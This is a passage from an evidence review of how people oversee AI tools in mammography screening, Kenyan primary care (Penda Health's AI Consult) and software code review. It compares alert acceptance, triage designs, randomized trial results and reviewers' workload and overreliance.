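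### How radiologists responded to alerts

Of the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 had scans suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the software displayed only 2,233 alerts.

| Safety net in the AI group | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Alerts displayed | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 |

The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That is probably true of most, but a second radiologist also read each scan and might have flagged some.

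The German radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who answered first seldom switched to the AI's answer. The German alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, and each marked a place to look again. Accepting an alert only sent the scan to a conference, which dismissed half of the accepted alerts, so it committed the radiologist to very little.

It is not yet clear how well the radiologists told correct alerts from wrong ones, because some of the scans behind the 1,156 alerts they rejected may have contained cancers. If 1% did, radiologists accepted about 94% of the correct alerts. If 10% did, they accepted only 64%. In both cases they also accepted more than 40% of the wrong alerts. That error rate is tolerable when colleagues check the result before anyone recalls the patient.

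A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI as a safety net for human readers, who never saw its output. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the scan for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan with the AI's marks. This spared the first readers from having to judge whether they had been wrong, but it required extra time from the hospital's most experienced staff.

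### Scans the AI rated normal

Radiologists read scans tagged "normal" in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for unclassified scans and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear how much of the difference the tag caused and how much arose because clear scans are quick to read anyway.

If the tag made radiologists careless, they should have found fewer of the cancers that the AI had wrongly rated normal. The AI also scored the control group's scans, which allows a rough comparison.

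| Scans the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. This is a raw calculation from only 45 cancers, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. Differences in reading habits may also have distorted the comparison. The other rows don't fit the explanation well either, because careless readers should have sent fewer of these scans to a conference and recalled fewer women, and the AI group did neither.

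Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found after alerts. But neither feature helps with a cancer that the AI mistakes for normal tissue, because the tag leads the radiologist to expect no cancer and no alert can appear.

Eisemann and colleagues also modeled a program in which nobody reads the scans rated normal. Reading work would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would be 16.7% higher than in the control group. The case for this is reasonable because reading those scans in the AI group led to 1,905 recalls but found only 20 cancers. However, the model counts a cancer as lost only if a radiologist in the study found it, and half of these readings took 16 seconds or less.

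### Why PRAIM cannot settle the question

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, so women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists could also see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI software, which had a separate tab for them, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program had better zoom for part of the study and made it easier to share marks at the conference. As a result, the AI had tagged 59% of scans as normal in the AI group, compared with 53% in the control group.

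The researchers had not expected this, so they changed their analysis, weighting the data so that the two groups matched on who read the scans and on whether the AI had rated them normal. This adjusts for the habit they knew about, but not for unrecorded reasons for switching. For example, a radiologist might have opened a scan in the AI software, noticed something odd and moved to the program with better zoom. That would have shifted likely cancers into the control group and made the AI look worse than it was, though other habits could have made it look better.

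A check that replaced the AI with a placebo found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −10% to +12%. The comparison of 20 cancers with 25 has no such adjustment. Some radiologists in the control group had probably seen the tags too. Vara employees co-wrote the study, which is another reason to want a randomized trial.

Random assignment would remove these problems, but it would not reveal the cancers that everyone missed. To find those, researchers have to follow the women and count interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between one screening and the next. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on scans from 115,973 British women. The system detected 91.3% of the cancers found at that screening, but 54.1% when the researchers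 also counted cancers found over the next 39 months. On that wider count, the first human reader detected 43.7%.

Follow-up matters most for low-risk scans. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used a sample with extra cancer cases and an AI that scored scans from 1 to 10. The scans scoring 5 or less, a little over half of the sample, included 15 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 74 that appeared later. Many of the 74 would have been invisible at the time. Estimates reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the previous scan. That would be 15 to 22 of the 74, though probably fewer because the AI also gave these scans low scores. Counting only the cancers found at screening among low-scoring scans can therefore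 miss as many visible cancers as it includes.

The German researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years. This should show how many normal-tagged women in each group developed cancer and how many of the rejected alerts were correct. It should also help show whether finding the extra cancers was useful. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never would. Radiologists found 1.4 of these cases per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. For invasive cancers, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8.

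### Triage in Sweden and Spain

The Swedish MASAI trial both randomly assigned women to groups and followed them up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its full results, for nearly 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans the AI rated low-risk, and two read those it rated high-risk. These radiologists could see the AI's risk score while reading, and its marks on the more suspicious scans. The design was therefore machine-centered and AI-first, but a person still read every scan.

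The trial mainly tested whether triage would let more cancers through, and it did not. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, which could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just within the trial's limit of 20% more. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

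The raw counts are a reason for some caution about the extra cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the next two years (82 against 93). The other 65 or so might have surfaced at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. Results from the next screening round will help to distinguish these possibilities.

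The AI strategy in the Spanish AITIC trial went further. No radiologist read the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers applied this strategy and ordinary double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women, so radiologists still read the low-risk scans as part of the ordinary double reading. According to the abstract in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and increased detection by 15.2%. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

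| | PRAIM | MASAI | AITIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists who read each low-risk scan | Two | One | None, in the AI strategy |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 5.7 and 6.7 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Recall rate, without and with AI | 3.8% and 3.7% | 2.0% and 2.2%* | 14.8% higher with AI |
| Reading workload with AI | Not compared | 44% lower* | 63.6% lower |

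*Interim results. Sánchez gives the recall rates for the first 80,033 women.

In AITIC, the extra cancers detected and the extra recalls both came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which is three-dimensional, detection and recall rates stayed about the same. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls were as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis under either strategy. The higher recall rate is therefore less worrying than it looks, though more healthy women still had to come back for tests.

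MASAI is the best evidence for a machine-centered design in any of the three fields. It shows that triage with a human reader for every scan can match or beat two radiologists working without AI. It doesn't show that triage is better than a safety net, and it can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks on the images. The totals don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

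The case for leaving scans unread is weaker, partly because an AI's threshold can stop working as intended. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system silently at 12 London sites, it flagged 11 to 12% of women for recall, at least twice the human rate. They had set the threshold using scans from 2016, and newer scans gave different scores. If scores shifted in the other direction, a triage system could clear scans that someone should have read. A radiologist reading the scans might notice this, but if no one read them, the problem could continue until the interval cancers appeared. The Spanish researchers seem aware of the risk. In *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Murphy quotes them as calling for automated image checks and continuous surveillance of the AI before any program stops reading such scans.

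### A critic in Kenyan primary care

Radiologists can decide from an image, but a primary care clinician has to take a history, choose tests, diagnose and treat, often within 15 minutes. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a physician. Clinical officers have three years of training followed by a supervised internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda's AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, comments on what the clinician has typed into the patient's record, so it is close to a critique design.

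In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get comments. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness of an on-request critic, because clinicians who are confident in a wrong judgment have no reason to click the button.

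Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which a clinician used the button to ask for the AI's comments. In 62% of these visits, the clinician did not change the notes in response. The reviewers considered the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

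Final notes may have reflected harmful advice more often than beneficial advice partly because the AI echoed what clinicians had already written. An audit of the cases with major safety concerns found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. The treatment would then appear in the final notes even though the clinician had not taken it from the AI. In such cases, clinicians count as following harmful advice if they leave their notes alone, while following beneficial advice usually requires a change. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

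### Ignored alerts

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software checks it and returns a color. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

The timing of the check mattered. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green mark because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

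*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Penda and OpenAI of 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software recorded what it would have displayed but kept it hidden, so the researchers could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved.

At the start, the rate of unresolved problems was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who received warnings resolved hardly more problems than those who received none. Some may not have seen the warnings in time, because the software was slow at busy times, early warnings did not always appear, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and sent each of them their own rate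 of unresolved warnings and their rank among colleagues. The rate of unresolved problems then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

Care appeared to improve only after this effort. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, which could be chance. In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The 108 physicians who rated a sample of the visits did not know which clinicians had the tool. But they rated written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The raters agreed only moderately well about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

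The ratings also indicate how far clinicians should trust the colors.

| Final color | Diagnoses rated as errors | Treatments rated as errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

A red warning was a fairly good sign of a problem, but the physicians judged about a third of the treatments that stayed red to be acceptable. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything. Under Penda's system, keeping to that correct decision would have worsened her ranking. Rewarding clinicians for clearing warnings probably makes them accept more objections, both correct and wrong. It also adds a machine-centered measure, the override rate, to a tool that otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician.

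Green is the more worrying color, because physicians found errors in one in three of the treatments marked green. A doctor who wrongly entered COPD for the breathless patient could well have received a green mark. Clinicians might be better off with a neutral sign that the check has finished.

In three of the seven safety reports from Penda's AI group, following the tool's advice would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One concerned an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen who died after the software issued several red warnings, including a recommendation to give oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings. In three other reports, the AI did not suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

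### The randomized trial of AI Consult

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool made patients better off. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

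Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the effect because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients.

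The clinicians' documented decisions did improve. In 2,000 visits that a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. As in the earlier study, the panel judged the visits from their records. The researchers examined prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs separately, and it did not clearly improve.

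Several things could explain why better plans came with similar outcomes. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as one of the researchers points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The groups may also have been too similar, because the earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began and some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool's warnings.

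Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Panel members had to read the AI's advice to judge this, which may have anchored them, and clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes. But these problems are unlikely to explain most of the unjustified ratings, because so few of the warnings were bad.

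The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, so these figures are a reasonable guide to ordinary use. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the earlier study clinicians with the tool took about 16 minutes and those without it took 13. Clinicians in the trial may have become quicker at dealing with warnings or spent less time considering them.

PRAIM's alerts appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, while in the earlier Kenyan study 35 to 45% of visits in the AI group began with a red warning. A clinician who sees a warning with every second or third patient cannot give each warning the 99 seconds that German radiologists typically took on a safety-net scan. Penda could raise its threshold for red warnings, but the physicians' ratings suggest that more real errors would then go without a warning.

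Measuring a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial that far. The AI would cost only about four US cents per patient, and Penda's clinics record some 400,000 visits a year, so most of the expense would come from enrolling patients and calling them afterwards to ask whether they had recovered.

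## Records of AI code review in use

The Kenyan trial had to pay a panel of physicians to read the notes and judge whether clinicians' decisions were good. Software projects, by contrast, produce much of their own evidence. GitHub keeps every review comment, every later version of the code and the time of each merge, so researchers can study AI reviewers on thousands of real changes without running a trial. However, these logs record what people did about a comment, not whether they were right.

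### Comments that led to changes

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 popular AI review tools built on GitHub Actions, a system for running automated steps on a project, such as an AI review of each new pull request. Of the 178 established projects that had set up one of these tools, 37% had no comments from it. Only four of the tools had produced enough comments in English to analyze.

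The researchers used language models to classify each comment by whether it contained a specific suggestion and whether later changes to the code implemented it. On the second question, the models' labels matched human labels about 91% of the time. The researchers also collected comments written by people in the same projects and periods.

| Reviewer | Comments | Specific enough to act on | Led to a change |
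| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 77% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 94% | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 60% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 80% | 0.9% |
| People | 1,166 | 80% | 60.0% |

The tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. Developers acted on 16% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments when it used GPT-4, compared with 5.5% when it used GPT-3.5. But using GPT-4 did not guarantee a high rate, since code-review-gpt also used it and had the lowest rate of all. Tools that attached comments to particular lines did better than those that commented on a whole file.

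Some of the gap between 19% and 60% probably arises because a human reviewer can withhold approval until the programmer responds, while ignoring a bot usually has no consequences. Programmers' experience explains less of the gap. Human reviewers commented mostly on the work of relative newcomers, who also acted on more of the AI's comments. Yet programmers with at most 124 earlier commits (saved sets of changes) still acted on only 16% of specific AI comments, compared with about 80% of specific human ones.

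Sun and colleagues describe one case in which arguing with the AI improved its advice. The AI proposed testing that the first and last timestamps in a dataset stay exactly the same after the program thins the data. A senior developer objected first that thinning drops points, and then that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The AI replied with a test that allowed for rounding, and the developer adopted it. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such exchanges go well.

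*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer tools. In 300 open-source projects that used AI reviewers heavily, developers adopted 16.6% of the replacement code that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of what people suggested. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each. They did not adopt the other 73,000 or so from AI reviewers and 11,000 or so from people.

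Many of those 73,000 may still have been useful, because a suggestion can point to a real problem even if the developer prefers another solution. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions and the responses to them. In 29% of cases, the suggested code was wrong. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, and in 11% the developer claimed to have fixed it, but the researchers found no matching change.

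### How developers answered CodeRabbit

Developers' replies can show why they ignored a comment. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, from 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They sorted 297 by hand, then had GPT-5.1 sort the rest.

| Developer's response | Share of comments with a reply |
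| --- | --- |
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Discussed it with colleagues | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as mistaken, redundant or out of scope | 32.7% |
| Rejected it as valid but unwanted | 23.6% |

The valid but unwanted comments often concerned shortcuts that the developer had taken on purpose. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended handling errors in a new function, and the developer answered that the code was only a prototype. A typical mistaken comment warned of an endless loop that could not occur, because the server controlled when the loop ended.

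The 36.4% isn't comparable with the 19.2% in the GitHub Actions study because it counts only comments that developers replied to. CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments on the code, and developers replied to 31,073 of them, about 9%. If they had ignored all the others, the acceptance rate would be 3.4%, but that is surely too low, since many developers fix a problem without replying. The trend within the study is more informative, with the accepted share rising by about half a percentage point a month, or roughly 12 points over the two years.

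These replies can't be used to measure how often developers catch the AI's errors either. Developers rejected many comments as false alarms, but they were also the ones judging whether the comments were correct. A correct warning that a developer wrongly dismissed therefore counts as the AI's mistake, and a false alarm that a developer accepted counts as a success.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a team could hide them. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, but developers had accepted or discussed about a third of the comments it would have hidden. Such a filter learns which comments developers dislike, and those comments can be correct. If a team habitually dismisses warnings about error handling, the filter will stop showing them, and the AI's criticism will drift toward the team's existing views,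 much as it does in AI echoing.

### What the share of comments acted on leaves out

The share of comments acted on is a rough measure of precision, so a reviewer can score higher while finding fewer defects. Suppose a pull request contains ten defects. One reviewer finds two of them, posts a comment on each, and scores 100% because the author acts on both. Another posts twenty comments, finds six of the defects, and scores 30% because the author acts only on the six comments that identify them.

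Defects that nobody flagged don't affect either score. To count them, researchers need code with known bugs, as in the controlled tests by Yang and colleagues. Researchers also can't tell from the activity logs what a human reviewer overlooked because the AI's comments drew her attention elsewhere.

The measure also undervalues questions, which may help a second person understand the code without leading to an edit. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect.

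Acting on a comment also does not always improve the code. In the same study, files grew by an average of 0.24 lines after developers adopted an AI suggestion and 0.09 lines after they adopted a human one. AI suggestions slightly increased the code's complexity, while human ones slightly reduced it. These differences are tiny per suggestion but could add up over thousands.

### A company that doubled its output

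The strongest evidence for machine-centered code review comes from a company that measured its whole output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

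| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |

The firm met its target in the tenth month. Not all of the increase was due to AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that using it raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. They found no sign that developers had padded the count by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. By the end, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written changes.

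People at this firm still reviewed two-thirds of the changes, but total volume had tripled, so the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Newman and colleagues describe a company with this kind of mandate as one where AI review largely replaced human review, which is too strong a description of this firm.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week than those who submitted other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been more active in general.

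This seriously challenges the case for human-centered review. If the human reviews that disappeared had been catching many bugs that the AI reviewers and automated tests missed, reverts and repairs should have increased. A company could reasonably conclude from these figures that human review of every change isn't worthwhile, at least in newer code.

The conclusion is weaker for older code, because AI barely increased output in projects the firm had created before 2022. The firm began approving some changes automatically only late in the study, so most of the evidence on reverts comes from a period when people still reviewed most changes. The study also had no comparison group that kept full human review while its output doubled.

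### What reverts can miss

Programmers usually revert a change when it breaks something soon after the merge and undoing it is easier than repairing it. Many serious problems don't show up as early breakage that is easy to undo.

- **Security flaws.** Suppose a new page checks that a customer has logged in, but not that the invoice she requests is her own. It works for every honest customer, and nobody reverts it until someone types in another invoice number.
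- **Design decay.** An AI may write a fifth copy of a tax calculation instead of reusing the first. The copy works. The cost comes two years later, when the tax rate changes and a programmer updates four of the five.
- **Lost understanding.** If no person has read a piece of code closely, nobody can explain it when it fails at night or when a customer wants it to behave differently.

Shares also don't show how many failures people have to handle. If the number of pull requests triples and the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverts also triples, and the people who respond to failures have to deal with every one.

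He and colleagues accept most of these limits. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower harm. They cite studies in which AI-written code accumulated technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) and weakened developers' understanding. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than code written without it. So it would be wrong to assume that any hidden harm must be large. Two or three more years of data from the same company would help, particularly if they included security incidents and the time needed to modify AI-written code.

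### AI reviewers of AI-written code

When one AI writes a code change and another reviews it, a person may still decide whether to merge it, but every judgment she sees comes from a machine. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub activity up to April 2026 for the signatures that AI products leave. They identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests per quarter rose from about 100 at the start of 2025 to more than 80,000 by that summer.

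In most cases the same product wrote and reviewed the code. When an AI reviewed code by Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, the reviewer was Copilot about 96% of the time. This raises the problem of shared errors from the theory section, because a model that misreads a requirement when writing code may misread it again when reviewing it. The dataset can't be used to test this because it doesn't record which changes had defects or which models the products used, and two products with different names may use the same model.

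It also doesn't show that people were absent, since the researchers collected only reviews by AI products. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covered both human and AI reviews in popular projects. Of about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and 16% had some human participation. These figures may still understate human oversight, since a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything.

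### How volume changes the design

A hypothetical reviewer has ten hours a week for twenty pull requests. She spends half an hour on each and writes her own comments before reading the AI's. When her colleagues start using coding agents, she gets forty pull requests a week and has only fifteen minutes for each, so she starts reading the AI's comments first to save time. A month later, she reads closely only the files the AI has flagged, and if it has flagged nothing, she glances at the change and approves it.

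Her team's policy still requires a person to review every change, and nobody has decided to alter the process. But the review has become machine-centered, because the AI now assesses each change first and its flags determine what she reads.

The records from the company with the doubling target fit this account fairly well. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Approving without comment isn't necessarily careless, because the AI may already have raised everything worth raising. The logs also don't record which comments a reviewer read first. Still, reviewers with twice the load probably gave each change less thought than before.

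Long waits put further pressure on reviewers. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes were merged without written human comments. Developers who want a change merged quickly therefore have a good reason to avoid that kind of review.

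Heavy use of AI may also reduce the attention that human-written code gets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may have been overloaded, but the rate could also have fallen because pull requests got longer or because AI reviewers had already made the obvious comments.

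Adding an AI reviewer does not reliably solve the problem of keeping up with review volume. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and track which code people no longer read. For example, a company might require close human review of code that handles payments and let an AI approve corrections to the documentation. Reviewers of the payment code would also need enough time to write their own comments before reading the AI's.

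## Interviews and workshops with the people who oversee

An activity log can record that a reviewer approved a change without comment, but researchers have to ask her whether she was satisfied with it, in a hurry or tired of reading. Overseers' answers are good evidence about workload and motives, but much weaker evidence about how many errors people catch, because nobody can report a mistake they didn't notice.

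### Code reviewers at a large software company

Newman and colleagues studied reviewers at a multinational software company that encourages its developers to use AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of employees who had recently commented on code. About 9% of those invited, or 2,590 people, responded in July and August 2026, and each saw only some of the questions. About 320 people compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding.

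| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My reviewing has shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that changes address the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Reviews feel less like chances to mentor | 62% | 19% |
| Reviewing drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for reviewing | 53% | 19% |
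| Reviewing is less useful for keeping up my understanding of the code* | 43% | 38% |

*Not a statistically significant difference.

The interviewees gave two reasons for the shift toward design and intent. AI tools now catch many small defects, which frees people to think about larger ones. Reviewers also have too much code to read line by line, and one said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". The second reason is a concern. In the survey, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% said it had become less common.

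Reviewers have also lost a way of deciding how closely to read. They used to read a colleague's changes faster if that colleague typically wrote good code. Now they often can't tell how much of a change the author has read, and 49% said authors are more often unable to explain their own changes (26% said less often). One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as they once reviewed only an intern's.

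Most respondents (82%) had used AI for reviewing. 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Both can be true, because a review can get better overall while the person contributes less to it. Respondents had found ways to deal with the other main problems of AI review, such as wordy or inaccurate comments, but not with overreliance.

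The survey also asked which two practices had helped most, apart from using AI to review. The most common choice was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, with or without AI (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%) and writing down unwritten knowledge about the code (19%). Only 3% chose meetings or messages about review culture.

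Having the code's author run the AI review could be a good compromise between the two designs. If the author fixes what the AI finds before submitting, the reviewer gets cleaner code and no list of AI comments to distract her from the rest of the code. But Newman and colleagues note that they measured whether people found a practice helpful, not whether it worked.

The interviews and the survey sometimes gave different results. Interviewees complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored their comments, while survey respondents said both had become less common. The researchers suggest that heavy reviewers meet these problems more often. Interviewing only the busiest reviewers would have given a misleading picture of the company. The survey may also be biased, since people with strong feelings about reviewing were probably more likely to answer it. Three of the four researchers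 work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

### Who answers for an AI-assisted review

Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, asked 100 developers how they expected code review to change over the next five years. The developers worked at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank, and answered between December 2024 and November 2025. The questions did not focus on AI, but many respondents brought it up. They typically expected AI to make a first pass and people to remain responsible, partly for legal reasons. One expected to have to check both the code and "the AI review of the code".

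Of the respondents, 47% expected to spend more time reviewing, 30% about the same and 23% less. These are predictions, and when there is more code, a firm can also have people review a smaller share of it, as the company with the doubling target did.

The interviews by Newman and colleagues show how responsibility can shift in daily work. One developer avoided running an AI review on colleagues' changes because it would have meant verifying everything the AI raised. Another described how AI softens criticism: the reviewer can attribute a complaint to the AI, and the author can reply that the AI wrote the code. This may make reviews friendlier, and 31% of respondents said authors now take comments less personally (12% disagreed). But it also gives the reviewer and the author an easy way to avoid responsibility for a change they should both answer for.

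### How practitioners explain shallow reviews

To get a wider range of opinion, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. A language model labeled the claims in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and the researchers used the labels to build a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

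Many of the links form a loop. Coding agents produce more changes, so reviewers read each one less closely. They miss more defects, and because they learn less about the code, the next change is harder to review. Polished code makes this worse because, as one source put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Skepticism toward AI-written code counteracts this but slows review.

According to another link in the theory, reviewers who concentrate on design and intent gradually stop understanding how the code works, even if they review attentively. If so, some of the 71% who reported a shift to higher-level reviewing may be losing knowledge they will need when something breaks.

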